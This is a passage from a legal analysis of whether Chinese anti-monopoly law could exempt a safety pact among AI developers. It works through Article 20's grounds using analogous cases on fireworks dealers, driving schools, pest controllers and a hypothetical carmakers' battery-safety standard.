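The second reason is surprising, because the statute requires no proof about competition under the last ground. The summary is short, and the regulator may also have been answering another of the company's arguments. But if it did require this proof for the exemption, the last ground is harder to use than the statute suggests. Developers who found a law or State Council document that seemed to permit their pact should still prepare evidence on competition.

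Han Kun concluded that proving an exemption remained difficult in practice. All three claims failed, and the one partial success, in Ningbo, was overturned on appeal. Three cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and successful claims may be harder to find than failed ones. A regulator that rejects a claim explains why in its penalty decision, but if it accepts the claim and drops the case, it has no penalty to announce. Companies that persuade an official informally may also leave no public record.

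Other pleas can also be mistaken for exemption claims. Five driving schools in Xintian County, Hunan, agreed in November 2018 to enrol learners jointly and charge the same fees. A year later they admitted to the regulator that this had broken the law and asked for a lighter penalty. In 2021 four of them instead denied that the agreement was a monopoly and asked for no penalty, arguing that they were in financial difficulty, the conduct had been short and they had corrected it at once (Hunan Administration for Market Regulation, 2022). These arguments might reduce a fine, but none is a ground for exemption under Article 20, and a company that escapes punishment without an exemption still has to stop the conduct.

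The cases in which regulators and courts might have considered an exemption are fairly similar. Han Kun counted 14 penalty decisions about monopoly agreements on SAMR's website in 2022. Eleven involved horizontal agreements, all of which included price fixing. Three also divided markets, and one also limited output and organised a boycott. None restricted new technology. The horizontal cases in the Supreme People's Court's 2025 selection, listed by 环球网, concern cement, camphor, concrete and formaldehyde. Driving schools also recur. The Chongqing Administration for Market Regulation (2025) investigated seven in one district after a tip-off from the public.

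These published cases mostly involved companies making excuses for higher prices, not companies giving up a profitable product because it might be dangerous.

### When safety is the stated reason

A fireworks case from Henan province is closer to AI safety than any of these three, although it is unclear whether the companies asked for an exemption. Jiang Shan, a law professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, describes the case in *论协议型企业联营的反垄断规制* (2017), an article on how competition law should treat joint operations.

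In 2015 five fireworks dealers in Gushi County agreed to run their businesses jointly. They said they wanted to regulate how fireworks were made, stored and sold, manage safety better and remove hazards. But they also changed the packaging on fireworks of the same specification and sold them at a uniform retail price. Prices rose by 15–20% while the dealers' purchase costs stayed the same. The provincial regulator penalised them, and Jiang treats the case as a typical cartel disguised as a joint operation.

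The price rise made this an easy case. Dealers could have inspected each other's warehouses without agreeing on what to charge, so the price term contributed nothing obvious to safety. An AI pact with no price term would avoid that problem, but a regulator could apply the same reasoning to its other terms. The regulator might ask why a test for dangerous biological knowledge required every signatory to postpone a model that had already passed.

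The Supreme People's Court took a similar approach to patents in another 2021 ruling. Taipu, which makes switches that adjust the voltage of electrical transformers, had sued its competitor Huaming for patent infringement, and the two settled in 2016. Huaming agreed to make only certain kinds of switch, and to get the other kinds from Taipu and resell them at prices linked to Taipu's. Three years later Huaming sued to escape the settlement. The first court found no monopoly agreement, but the Supreme People's Court disagreed and declared the settlement void. It reasoned that the restrictions had no real connection with what the patent protected, and that the companies were using the patent as cover for dividing the market, limiting output and fixing prices.

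According to Jingtian & Gongcheng's *Latest Judicial Practice With Horizontal Monopoly Agreements* (2022), the Court also held that the parties' motives are "for reference only" when judges decide whether an agreement is a monopoly agreement. The main question is whether it restricts competition. Good intentions would therefore do little to keep a safety pact outside the prohibition. They become relevant under Article 20, whose first six grounds each describe a purpose, but the developers would need evidence that the pact serves one of those purposes.

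In a ruling on a drug-patent settlement the same year, AstraZeneca v Jiangsu Aosaikang, the Court suggested that one way to test an agreement's effect on competition is to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Developers could use the same comparison to show a benefit, for example by pointing to dangerous flaws that joint testing found and each company's own tests had missed. A pact that delayed a model's release would be harder to defend this way, because nobody would see what the model would have done if released on time.

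### Telling joint work from a disguised cartel

Jiang's article addresses how to distinguish useful cooperation between competitors from a cartel, a problem that also arises in the driving-school and vehicle-inspection cases. Competitors sometimes combine part of their businesses to do something that none of them could do as well alone. But they can also set up a joint company, or sign a contract with "cooperation" in its title, simply to stop competing. Regulators risk discouraging useful projects if they treat all such arrangements as cartels, and allowing real cartels if they accept the label the parties chose.

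The main difference, in Jiang's view, is whether the companies pool resources. The companies should have to prove that they do, though a description of what they have combined and why it helps can be enough at this stage. Jiang proposes five steps for a court or regulator:

1. Check that the joint operation is real. If the companies have pooled nothing, treat the agreement as a cartel.
2. Look for harm to competition, taking the companies' market power into account. If there is no significant harm, stop.
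3. Consider how close the joint work is to the market. Joint research deserves the lightest control, and joint selling the strictest.
4. Ask whether each restriction is necessary for the joint work.
5. Weigh the benefits, including those that reach consumers, against the harm, and make sure that substantial competition survives.

The Guizhou agreement would probably fail at the first step, because C and D closed instead of bringing their staff and equipment into a larger business. The contract also kept C's equipment away from anyone who might have used it to open a new station in the county. The Luqiao schools created a joint company, so they might have reached the third step. But the company collected fees from customers, which put it at the end of the scale where Jiang wants the strictest control.

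A joint company does not turn its owners into one business either. Jiang cites a new-car insurance centre in Loudi, Hunan, that the local insurance association set up with 11 insurers and a broker. All new-car policies had to go through the centre, and the agreements gave each insurer a fixed share of the business. If the insurers still made their own decisions and kept their own profits, the centre was only a place where they carried out their agreement. The same reasoning would apply to a jointly owned AI safety institute whose members remained rivals in everything else.

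Jiang's steps are a proposal, and the Supreme People's Court has been stricter on at least one point. Jiang accepts that benefits to competition are hard to measure and suggests that a judge could infer their size from how thoroughly the companies have combined their work. The Luqiao ruling makes such inferences harder to rely on, because the Court required specific evidence that a joint company saved money. Developers therefore could not expect the Court to accept that a joint laboratory makes models safer just because they had invested heavily in it.

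The proposal is more encouraging for research. Jiang sees joint research as the stage when cooperation helps competition most, because the companies do not yet have a product to sell. In Jiang's view, it should not normally cause concern as long as the partners do not coordinate the pace of research and do not restrict the use of the results in ways unrelated to the research. Term C of the pact, joint safety research, could meet both conditions. Term E, which caps computing power or pauses training, would not meet the first because it is an agreement about the pace of research.

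Jiang's first step would be a problem for terms D and E before their benefits were considered. Developers who agree to hold back a model or stop training are not pooling anything, so this test would treat their agreement as a cartel. The test was meant for companies that claim to produce something better or more cheaply together, and its final step weighs benefits against harm to competition. Fewer accidents would not obviously count on either side. Article 20 is broader, because its public-interest ground does not require companies to pool resources or make a market more competitive.

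## Technological improvement and unified standards as grounds for exemption

Chinese competition guidelines generally favour joint research and common standards, even between competitors. Each has its own ground for exemption in Article 20, and the two grounds work differently.

Ground 1 covers agreements to improve technology or develop new products, without specifying how. Ground 2 covers agreements to improve quality, lower costs or increase efficiency, but only through common standards or specialisation. Carmakers that shared showrooms to cut costs would not qualify under ground 2, because sharing showrooms involves neither.

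The three purposes in ground 2 make more sense as alternatives than as joint requirements. The Chinese text of the AML separates them only with a list comma (、), so a strict reader might require all three at once. Few safety standards would then qualify, because a safer product often costs more to make. But the same comma separates saving energy, protecting the environment and providing disaster relief in ground 4, and nobody would expect one agreement to do all of those.

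Suppose five rival carmakers are worried about a battery fire risk that the law does not yet cover. They first agree on a common test, in which a laboratory drives a nail into a charged battery and times how long passengers would have to escape. Next they agree on a minimum score of 30 minutes. Finally they agree not to sell any car that scores less.

### Joint research under ground 1

The five carmakers might also try to develop a battery that doesn't burn. The *Anti-Monopoly Guidelines for the Automobile Industry* (2019), from the State Council's Anti-Monopoly Commission, would give them some official support. The Commission dated the guidelines January 2019, but SAMR published them only in September 2020, according to The Brattle Group's *2020 Antitrust Annual Report* (2021). The guidelines therefore use the law's old article numbers.

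According to these guidelines, agreements between competitors on research, specialisation, technical standards, joint production or joint purchasing usually raise efficiency, promote competition and benefit consumers. In an example close to the battery project, the Commission says that companies working together on new-energy vehicles (mainly electric, plug-in hybrid and fuel-cell cars) can share the investment risk, become more efficient and serve the social public interest.

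That support is limited, because the guidelines do not presume that agreements between competitors are exempt. The carmakers would have to prove that their own project qualifies. The guidelines do presume an exemption for some restrictions on where and to whom dealers may sell, if the company imposing them lacks significant market power. The Commission's favourable view of joint research takes up only one paragraph. It did not discuss horizontal agreements in more detail because it saw no significant difference between cars and other industries, so its view is relevant to other industries too.

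The Commission's *Anti-Monopoly Guidelines on Intellectual Property* (2019), issued on the same day, explain what can go wrong. Joint research usually saves money and makes research more efficient, but regulators may check whether the agreement:

- stops a partner from doing research in unrelated fields, alone or with outsiders
- stops a partner from doing further research after the joint project ends
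- controls who owns or uses the intellectual property in new technology from unrelated fields

A clause barring one of the carmakers from studying driverless cars would be suspicious, as would a promise never to improve the battery after the project ended. The list does not mention a promise to avoid competing battery research during the joint project. The carmakers would probably need an exemption for that promise, but they could defend it more easily, as a way to keep every partner's best engineers on the shared project.

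The intellectual property guidelines also set five conditions that an agreement must normally meet before a regulator credits it with benefits for innovation or efficiency. The agreement must cause the benefit, restrict competition less than the companies' other reasonable options, and neither eliminate nor severely restrict competition. It must not seriously obstruct other companies' innovation, and consumers must share the gains. Several of these conditions resemble what Article 20 requires companies to prove, but Article 20 has no separate condition about other companies' innovation. A carmaker whose agreement involved patents should still expect the regulator to ask about this.

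The most detailed official account of ground 1 is in the *Anti-Monopoly Guidelines for the Pharmaceutical Sector* (2025), which the same commission, since renamed, issued on 24 January 2025 (Li, 2025, *Nation issues new anti-monopoly guidelines for pharma sector*). Under these guidelines, drug companies can rely on ground 1 if they do research together or if one pays another to do it. The research may concern a new drug, a new use or form of a drug, or a new way of making one.

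In deciding such a claim, the regulator considers:

- the economic and social benefits of the results
- the relationship between the parties and their control over the market
- what the agreement restricts, how, and how severely
- whether the agreement is necessary to complete the research

Signing a research agreement is therefore not enough. If the five carmakers also fixed the price of cars that use the new battery, they would probably fail on the last point, because the engineers could do the same work whatever the cars cost.

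Under the same guidelines, competing drug companies generally break the law if they agree to restrict investment in new drugs or research on them. Ground 1 is therefore easiest to use when companies combine their research and much harder when they agree to do less of it.

### Whether slower development can count as improvement

Suppose all five carmakers are working on a new kind of battery that stores twice as much energy but catches fire more easily. They agree to stop developing it until they know how to prevent the fires. The agreement slows one line of development to make cars safer, much as an AI pact might delay a dangerous model. It is unclear whether this can count as improving technology under ground 1.

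The carmakers could start with the word "improve" (改进), which does not have to mean faster progress or better performance. A battery that stores less energy but rarely burns may be the better technology. The pharmaceutical guidelines list safer drugs among the benefits that consumers can share. They also cover dominant companies that replace an old patented drug with a new one to keep generic competitors out. Regulators can consider whether the new drug is significantly safer, as well as whether it works better, when judging whether this is an abuse.

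The structure of Article 20 also supports the carmakers. Ground 2 limits companies to particular means, so the legislature could have written a similar limit into ground 1 if it had wanted one. Article 20 can also exempt agreements that limit new technology, though not necessarily under ground 1.

Article 17 prohibits competitors from restricting the development of new technology or new products, while ground 1 of Article 20 exempts agreements to improve technology or develop new products. Both use the term "new products" (新产品). If companies could stop work on a product and call that an improvement, ground 1 would permit much of what Article 17 forbids.

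The official examples also support a narrower reading, because they describe companies doing research together or paying for it, not agreeing to leave it undone. The pharmaceutical guidelines count making drugs safer and bringing them to market sooner as benefits to consumers. The carmakers could claim the safety benefit, but their agreement would delay products.

The AML's aim of encouraging innovation does not settle the matter. In *反垄断法“鼓励创新”的功能定位及其实现* (2023), Guo Chuankai argues that competition law has focused too narrowly on static efficiency, roughly how well companies make and sell existing products. Guo wants regulators to act against conduct that looks efficient but blocks innovation, and to leave lawful conduct alone if it promotes innovation, even when it reduces static efficiency.

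The carmakers could argue that buyers would lose a longer-range car for a while in return for better fire protection. An opponent would reply that the agreement blocks an innovation, the longer-range car. Guo's distinction doesn't help much here, because the agreement may promote one innovation and block another.

The case against Ground 1 is stronger if the carmakers only stop work, because a pause alone would leave the fire risk unchanged. Ground 1 becomes more plausible if they also set up a laboratory to solve the fire problem and end the pause when it succeeds. The research would then be the improvement, and the pause would be one restriction in a research agreement.

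The carmakers would still have to explain why the research needed the pause, since each company could study fires while it kept developing the new battery. Their best answer is probably that a company close to launching a product has little reason to put its best engineers on a safety fix that will also help its rivals. A pause would remove that conflict. This argument is reasonable, but the carmakers would need evidence that companies had held engineers back from safety work, and that a smaller restriction, such as a promise to lend the laboratory a certain number of staff, would not have been enough.

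A fixed end date would also help. The automobile guidelines describe a temporary restriction that companies commonly defend under the exemption clause. A supplier may need to control resale prices for up to nine months after a new-energy model first goes on sale to dealers. The Commission considered this necessary to encourage dealers to promote the model and to bring new products successfully to market. The comparison is limited, because the restriction is vertical and helps a new car reach buyers, whereas the battery pause would keep a new car from them. Still, the guidelines show that the Commission can accept less competition for a short time for the sake of a new technology.

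No published exemption ruling has addressed an argument like the carmakers'. If the only real benefit of their agreement is fewer fires, they may do better to rely on the social public interest ground, which does not require them to show that they improved any technology.

### What a common standard does for buyers

A standard can serve all three purposes of ground 2. The intellectual property guidelines recognise that common standards can make products interchangeable, lower costs, raise efficiency and assure quality. The guidelines cover only standards that involve intellectual property, but the benefits do not depend on patents.

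Without a common battery test, each carmaker can choose a test that its own cars pass. One might advertise that its battery survived a fall, and another that its battery survived a fire. A common test lets buyers compare the batteries. It can also save money, since a battery supplier that sells to all five carmakers needs to pass one test instead of five.

The carmakers should have little trouble connecting fire safety to quality, even though ground 2 mentions only quality. The Standardization Law (2017 revision), which governs technical standards in China, lists raising the quality of products and services separately from protecting health, life and property. But the aims of a law can overlap, and most buyers would consider a battery that catches fire to be of poor quality. The carmakers will find it harder to prove that their standard improves fire safety.

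Specialisation, the other means in ground 2, could apply to the testing. One carmaker's laboratory might do the nail test, another's might test crash damage, and each would accept the other's results. This would avoid duplicate equipment without changing which cars anyone sells. If one company instead agreed to make only small cars and another only vans, they would be dividing the market by product. Ground 2 might still cover that arrangement, but the companies would have to prove that specialising lowered their costs and that customers got a share of the savings.

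China's Standardization Law recognizes private standards, set by associations and companies, as well as national, industry and local ones. Only national standards can be mandatory. The state encourages companies to adopt its recommended standards. An association's standard applies to members who have agreed to adopt it and to anyone else who chooses to.

In its opinions, Xiamen's market regulator (2022) requires association and company standards to be based on research, practical experience and experiments. The standards should help make products safer and more interchangeable, and nobody may use an association standard to obstruct trade in goods and services. Shenzhen goes further in its *Measures for the Administration of Association Standards*, encouraging associations to write standards stricter than the recommended ones. A demanding battery standard would therefore suit Shenzhen's policy,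 but following the rules on standards does not exempt the carmakers from the AML.

The Commission's *Anti-Monopoly Guidelines on Trade Associations* (2024) prohibit an association from using a standard or a "self-discipline" pact to organise a monopoly agreement, unless the agreement meets the conditions of Article 20. An exemption therefore protects the association as well as its members. The association may advise its members on whether their agreement qualifies.

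### How a standard can shut out rivals

A sixth carmaker might protect its battery with a thick steel case that would stop the nail in a real accident, but the test requires the laboratory to remove the case first. Its cars could be as safe as anyone's and still get the worst score. If the other five carmakers wrote the test without inviting the sixth, they could have introduced this flaw by accident or on purpose.

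The intellectual property guidelines and SAMR's *Anti-Monopoly Guidelines on Standard-Essential Patents* (2024) let regulators consider whether the companies drafting a standard excluded a particular competitor or rejected its proposal without justification. (A standard-essential patent covers an invention that a company must use to comply with a standard.) Shenzhen's rules also require drafting to be open, transparent and fair. The five carmakers don't have to accept every proposal, but they should be able to give a technical reason for rejecting the one that would have tested the battery in its case.

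The carmakers could also exclude a rival by agreeing not to use any other test. Both the 2019 and 2024 guidelines list an agreement not to use competing standards as a factor in the analysis, but the 2024 version adds "without justification" (没有正当理由). With that wording, a company could argue that a second test would mislead buyers or let unsafe batteries through. The carmakers would still need to explain why everyone had to use only the nail test when buyers could look at the results of two tests.

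Under the 2024 guidelines, preventing a company from getting its product tested or certified may also be a problem. This could harm battery suppliers as much as carmakers. If the five carmakers buy only certified batteries and their laboratory will not test a new supplier's product, the supplier loses most of its customers even though its product has not failed a test.

Patents can have the same effect. If the test needs a sensor that one of the carmakers has patented, that company could charge its rivals a high price to use it. Under the 2024 guidelines, companies that help write a standard should disclose the patents it needs and promise to license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Breaking that promise is not automatically illegal, but it makes a competition problem more likely. SAMR describes these guidelines as non-binding, and they matter less if nobody has a patent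 on the test.

Compulsory adoption is harder to assess because the trade association guidelines restrict ordinary ways to enforce a safety standard. They prohibit associations from forcing members to carry out a monopoly agreement by expelling them, keeping their deposits, criticising them publicly or organising a boycott. They also prohibit associations from monitoring whether members comply with such an agreement, either directly or through a third party.

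But these prohibitions apply only to the enforcement of monopoly agreements, and an exempt agreement is not prohibited. An association that expels a carmaker for faking its test results has not necessarily done anything wrong. If the standard itself unlawfully excludes rivals, however, the expulsion can add to the association's penalty, because the guidelines allow a heavier penalty for an association that forces members into a monopoly agreement or stops them from leaving it.

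None of these warning signs automatically rules out an exemption, but they matter because the carmakers have the burden of proof. If they let every company comment on the draft, explained their technical choices and gave outsiders access to the laboratory, they would have documents to show that their aim was better batteries. They would have much less evidence of that if a closed committee set the standard and all its own members passed.

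### A test, a minimum and a ban

The carmakers' three agreements all concern the same battery standard, but they leave the companies with different amounts of freedom.

| Agreement | What each carmaker can still do | How well ground 2 fits |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Sell any car, whatever its score | Well, if an exemption is needed at all |
| Minimum | Sell a car that scores below 30 minutes, but without the common safety label | Well, if the level has a technical basis |
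| Ban | Sell only cars that score at least 30 minutes | Arguably, with much more to prove |

The test gives buyers information and leaves everything else to competition. A carmaker with a poor score can improve its battery, lower its price or persuade customers that the test is wrong. The main risk is how the companies share the results. Under the trade association guidelines, competitively sensitive information includes product quality, costs, research plans and future strategies, unless already public. That would cover the scores of unannounced cars, so an independent laboratory should keep early results confidential and publish only the final scores.

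A minimum shows buyers what score the industry considers good enough. In this example, a car whose battery lasts at least 30 minutes gets a common label, and carmakers can still sell cars without it. The label is easier to understand than a table of scores, but it may weaken competition among the cars that pass. If buyers see only the label, a company whose battery lasts 90 minutes gets no more credit than one whose battery lasts 31. Publishing the score next to the label would largely solve this.

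The carmakers would also have to explain why they chose 30 minutes. The minimum would be connected to quality if, for example, rescue workers needed 25 minutes to free passengers from a badly damaged car and the companies added a five-minute margin. But if they chose 30 because their own batteries lasted 32 minutes and a cheaper rival's lasted 28, the minimum would look like a way to keep the rival from getting the label.

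A minimum would become a ban in practice if the association expelled any member that sold a car without the label and membership was essential for doing business. If the carmakers jointly refused to buy batteries that scored below 30 minutes, the refusal could be a boycott of the suppliers who made them.

The ban takes a choice away from both buyers and carmakers. Like an AI pact's ban on releasing dangerous models, it could count as a limit on output or on new technology. The carmakers would therefore almost certainly need an exemption for it, though they might not need one for the test or the label.

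They could argue that ground 2 was written for binding standards. The Chinese verb is "unify" (统一), and a standard that companies can ignore does not unify their products. A voluntary standard also restricts competition much less, so it rarely needs an exemption. If ground 2 could never cover a binding standard, it would mainly protect agreements that were already lawful.

An opponent could accept that companies may bind themselves to a standard but deny that they may use one to remove products from the market. A common charging plug lets every car use every charger while carmakers still compete over the cars, but a ban on low-scoring batteries reduces the range of cars on sale and may raise the price of the cheapest one. The Standardization Law also reserves mandatory standards for the state. Association members can still agree to be bound by a private standard, but the law gives a judge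 reason to be cautious when competitors together impose a rule on most of the market.

The wording of ground 2 is probably broad enough to cover the ban, so the case would depend on evidence. The carmakers would have to show what the ban achieved that the published scores and the label did not. They might have data showing that buyers ignored the label, or could not tell what battery was in a used car. If most buyers had already stopped choosing low-scoring cars, the ban would add little safety but would still prevent a cheaper rival from selling to the rest.

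They could also point out that a burning car may destroy other cars in the same underground car park, so a buyer who accepts the risk in return for a lower price also exposes the neighbours to it. This harm is a good reason to restrict the sale of dangerous batteries, but it fits more naturally under the social public interest than under ground 2, which is about product quality, cost and efficiency.

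The carmakers could instead ask the state to make their minimum a mandatory national standard. Shenzhen's rules encourage associations to have their standards turned into national ones. A mandatory standard would bind every carmaker, including those that never joined the agreement, so the five would no longer need to promise each other anything. If they started the ban while waiting for the state to decide, they would still need an exemption for that period.

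## Social public interest, foreign trade and State Council exemptions

The carmakers' ban on fire-prone batteries would protect people who never bought such a battery, so it fits ground 4, which covers social public interests, better than grounds 1 and 2. An AI pact that holds back dangerous models also fits ground 4, because most of the people it would protect are not the developers' customers.

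Unlike ground 4, grounds 6 and 7 do not require further proof about competition and consumers. But a safety pact would be hard to exempt under either, because it has little to do with trade and no law or State Council document seems to provide for it.

### Which public interests count

Ground 4 names energy saving, environmental protection and disaster relief, but its list is open-ended. The legislature did not define "social public interest", so the ground's scope depends on how closely a new interest must resemble these examples.

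Competition alone tends to neglect all three. A factory pays for the filter it installs, but everyone downwind benefits, including people who buy from its rivals. Similarly, a developer that spends six months on safeguards against an AI-assisted epidemic bears the cost and may lose customers to a faster rival, while nearly everyone it protects has no dealings with it.

The fact that a safety pact tries to prevent disasters seems a weak objection to exempting it, because protecting the environment, which the exemption covers, is largely preventive. A strict reader could still object that disaster relief (救灾救助) means helping people after a disaster.

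A better objection comes from the rules that require Chinese government bodies to review their own draft measures for harm to competition. These rules make exceptions for certain aims. *Mission Impossible* (Han, Yin and Lu, 2021) quotes the 2017 exceptions, which list economic security, cultural security and national defence separately from environmental protection and other public interests. Ground 4 does not mention security, so a judge might infer that the legislature meant to exclude it. The inference isn't strong, because the government wrote that list ten years after the legislature wrote ground 4. Still, developers would be wiser to say they are protecting lives and health than to say they are defending national security.

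Public health is probably the safest comparison. SAMR offered to exempt cooperation against Covid-19 in 2020, partly on this ground, and courts in Guangdong accepted a public-health argument from pest controllers. An agreement to withhold a model that helps novices make a pathogen would be close to those cases. An agreement to withhold a model that can shut down hospitals or power stations would be only slightly less close. Agreements to prevent fraud or job losses fit less well, because those harms concern the public but look less like pollution or a disaster. Losing control of an AI system could be a disaster, but a competition regulator would have no experience of judging how likely it is.

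### The argument for withholding dangerous models

Developers who wanted to defend term D, the ban on releasing models above a danger threshold, could argue as follows:

1. Preventing mass harm from AI is a social public interest.
2. The developers made the agreement for that purpose.
3. Withholding dangerous models would reduce the harm.
4. Companies may pursue this interest by agreement, without waiting for the state.
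5. The agreement leaves enough competition, and consumers share the benefit.

Hardly anyone would deny that preventing an epidemic is in the public interest, but an opponent would ask how far that interest extends. Ladders and painkillers injure people too, and if "preventing harm" were enough, their makers could use it to defend a cartel. The developers can answer this by naming the harm in the pact and setting a high threshold. A pact covering "models that give novices substantial help with biological weapons" is much easier to defend than one covering "unsafe models".

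The developers' purpose is easier to attack. The largest companies would profit from a threshold just above their own models and just below a rival's next one, even if they sincerely feared the danger. Records showing that outside scientists proposed the threshold would strengthen their case, especially if the threshold also delayed a signatory's own product. A term about prices would weaken it, as happened with the fireworks dealers in Gushi, who also said they wanted to manage safety better.

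Opponents could also argue that the agreement would not reduce the harm, because the danger is speculative or because anyone can download a similar model from abroad. This could be a serious problem in court. *Sustainability Deficit in China's Competition Law*, a 2026 article in the journal *World Competition*, finds that Chinese judges in exemption cases tend to put ordinary competition analysis ahead of uncertain or long-term public benefits. General forecasts about AI would probably not persuade such a judge. A controlled test in which novices completed dangerous laboratory tasks only with the model's help would be much better evidence, though it would support withholding only that model or similar ones.

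The objection to companies acting without the state is more fundamental, because it would apply even if everyone agreed about the danger. An opponent could say that regulating public safety is the government's job. A ministry needs legal authority to ban a product and can bind every company, whereas competitors answer to their shareholders, have an interest in who gets to sell, and cannot bind anyone who refuses to sign. If they know of a danger, they can report it to the government.

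If state responsibility for a subject were enough by itself to rule out an exemption, ground 4 would cover almost nothing. China has an Environmental Protection Law and a law on cleaner production, yet the legislature still allowed companies to make agreements to protect the environment.

The objection is harder to answer if a regulator has already examined a model for biological risks and allowed its release, because a pact that blocks the model would then replace the regulator's judgment with that of the developer's rivals. If no regulator has yet considered the risk, the pact fills a gap. Developers could therefore strengthen their case by reporting the danger at once and ending their restriction when the government makes its own decision.

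American courts are less receptive to the argument that competition itself is dangerous. Cheng cites the US Supreme Court's 1978 ruling against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had banned competitive bidding, arguing that engineers who competed on price would do inferior work and endanger the public, and the Court rejected that defence. Chinese judges do not have to follow the ruling, and they have a written public-interest exemption that American judges lack. But developers who say that a race is making AI unsafe would be making much the same argument as the engineers.

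If the developers won all these disputes, they would establish only that ground 4 applies. They would still have to prove both further conditions. A pact might prevent a disaster and still not qualify for an exemption because it let three companies decide who could enter the market. Proving a larger public benefit would not make up for that, because the developers must meet each condition in Article 20 separately.

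### The pest controllers' public-interest defence

The Shenzhen pest control case, in which an association set a minimum price, is the nearest thing to a precedent for this argument. The courts found little effect on competition and also accepted a public-interest defence.

According to Cheng, the Shenzhen court said the AML does not promote pure price competition at the expense of social welfare. Pest controllers use toxic chemicals that can harm the public, workers and the environment, and their work helps control disease. The minimum price was based on an official price set 13 years earlier, and labour costs had risen a great deal since. The court reasoned that companies charging far less would struggle to pay their workers and would use inferior products, putting public health at risk.

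Han and colleagues treat the appeal judgment as a true exemption. They say the Guangdong High People's Court found that the minimum price was a prohibited agreement, then exempted it on public-interest grounds after the association had also proved that competition did not suffer and that consumers benefited. On that reading, it is the only one of the four exemption claims that succeeded.

In Cheng's account, the result looks less like an exemption because the courts found no proof that the agreement restricted competition. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and developers who cited the case would have to expect an opponent to argue that the small market share decided it.

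Cheng also thinks the public-interest reasoning went much too far, since it could justify price fixing for any product with some connection to public health. In the Nanjing concrete case, by contrast, the court summarily rejected the producers' argument that concrete was a special material whose quality depended on a minimum price.

Term D is more closely connected to safety than the pest controllers' price was. They raised prices in the hope that companies would spend the money on better chemicals, whereas Term D would keep the dangerous product off the market. But the Guangdong judgment dates from 2012, and the Supreme People's Court has since demanded specific evidence in the Luqiao driving-school case. A judge today would probably want more than a plausible explanation of how competition endangers the public.

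### What environmental agreements reveal about ground 4

Environmental protection is a better test of ground 4 than pest control because the legislature named it. China did so early. *Perspectives on Sustainability and Antitrust Law* calls Austria's later rule the "world's first green exemption", but notes that China had already enacted its public-interest exception.

In 2021, Wei Han (the scholar who praised the county court in the Guizhou vehicle-inspection case) and two Freshfields competition lawyers, Hazel Yin and Tracy Lu, considered whether the AML could do more for sustainable development. They were concerned that fear of the law could discourage competitors from working together to protect the environment or raise wages.

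A regulator can take sustainability into account in two ways. In what has been called the indirect model, it first finds that an agreement restricts competition and then exempts the agreement because of its public benefits. In the direct model, sustainability is part of the competition analysis itself, alongside factors such as quality and innovation.

Han and colleagues give the merger of the chemical companies Dow and DuPont, which China's Ministry of Commerce approved with conditions in 2017, as a possible example of the direct model. Dow already sold an insecticide against a major rice pest, and DuPont was about to launch a low-dose one that did less harm to the environment. The ministry worried that the merged company would invest less in research and delay new products. Han and colleagues infer that the ministry may have been considering the environment. If so, the environmental concern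 was a reason to keep two companies competing and to get a product launched sooner. An AI pact that delays products would have a much harder case, because it would need the public interest to outweigh competition.

The direct model could help developers who run shared safety tests, because published results make companies compete on safety. It would do less for a joint ban on release.

Han and colleagues prefer the indirect model and would reserve the direct one for exceptional environmental cases. They consider environmental and social goals hard to measure, and doubt that a competition regulator with limited staff is the right body to handle them. Other Chinese laws protect the environment and workers more directly. They conclude that the AML should play a more active role, but only in support of those laws.

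Han and colleagues also think the existing exemption is too hard to use. Companies have little guidance on how to prove that they have not severely restricted competition, and having to prove a benefit to consumers greatly reduces their chances of exemption. Han and colleagues suggest dropping the consumer condition for agreements with non-economic aims, or counting business customers as consumers. They would also exempt such agreements unless competition disappeared entirely.

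This disagreement over consumers arises partly because Chinese lawyers have not settled whose welfare the AML protects. If consumers' interests come first, the law can easily recognise a public benefit only if it reaches buyers directly. If the social public interest matters in its own right, as Article 1 suggests, benefits to other people can count too. AI developers would much prefer the second view, because a person their safety pact saves from an epidemic may never have used their models.

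The legislature did not adopt these proposals when it amended the AML in 2022, and both conditions still apply to ground 4. In January 2021 the Communist Party and State Council offices had published a plan for the regulator to write guidelines on exemptions, which Han and colleagues hoped would make the rules clearer. Five years later, *Sustainability Deficit* still finds no clear standards for identifying an environmental agreement, assessing its benefits or reviewing a claim. It calls the green exemption "largely dormant" and proposes bringing environmental experts into the review, with consultation before an agreement starts and monitoring afterwards.

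The environmental exemption may be dormant because companies rarely ask for it or because SAMR leaves harmless environmental agreements alone, so its dormancy doesn't prove that the regulator is hostile. But AI safety would be harder to argue because, unlike environmental protection, it isn't named in Article 20, and scientists have less experience measuring AI risks than pollution.

### The pandemic offer of April 2020

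On one occasion, SAMR publicly invited competitors to seek exemptions for work in the public interest. In a notice on competition enforcement issued on 4 April 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, it encouraged companies to help control the disease and get the economy working again, and promised to exempt cooperation agreements that met the AML's requirements. The notice appears in the annual report of 国家市场监督管理总局反垄断局, *中国反垄断年度执法报告（2020）*.

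Its examples followed the first four grounds of Article 20. They included research on medicines, vaccines, testing, medical devices and protective equipment, as well as common standards or specialisation to make pandemic supplies better or cheaper.

The agreements had to benefit technological progress, efficiency, the social public interest and consumers. SAMR still required both of the further proofs, even in a national emergency. It added a way for companies to apply for an exemption by telephone, email, fax, post or online message. It promised to contact applicants within two working days, but did not promise a decision by then.

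In the same notice, SAMR told provincial regulators to quickly and severely punish agreements that obstructed the pandemic response. It named joint price rises, output limits, market division and boycotts, and its priority products included masks, medicines and disinfectants. The exemptions were for companies that worked together to supply more or better goods. An AI pact to withhold products would look more like the conduct SAMR threatened to punish, unless the developers could show that the products themselves were the hazard.

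No exemption under the notice appears to have become public. Wu Zhenguo, who headed SAMR's anti-monopoly bureau, mentioned none in an interview in CPI Antitrust Chronicle's *Year of the Ox* (2021), though he listed the notice among the year's measures and reported faster merger reviews and more than 3,800 telephone consultations. SAMR's annual report counts 66 monopoly-agreement cases over 2016–2020, of which 61 ended in penalties and five in terminated investigations. Those figures would not include informal assurances given by telephone, for example to a vaccine maker.

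SAMR could issue a similar notice about AI safety without changing the law. It could, for example, state that preventing biological misuse is a social public interest and name an office to receive questions. This would settle little about term D but remove much of the uncertainty about joint testing and hazard warnings.

### Whether a pact with foreign developers could use ground 6

Ground 6 exempts agreements that protect legitimate interests in foreign trade and foreign economic cooperation. A safety pact between Chinese and American developers seems to be foreign cooperation.

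However, the agreement has to protect an interest in trade or economic cooperation, and having a foreign signatory does not by itself create one. Developers who want to prevent biological attacks are protecting the public, which falls under ground 4. If a foreign partner were enough, five Chinese carmakers could fix their prices at home and escape both conditions by inviting a German company to join.

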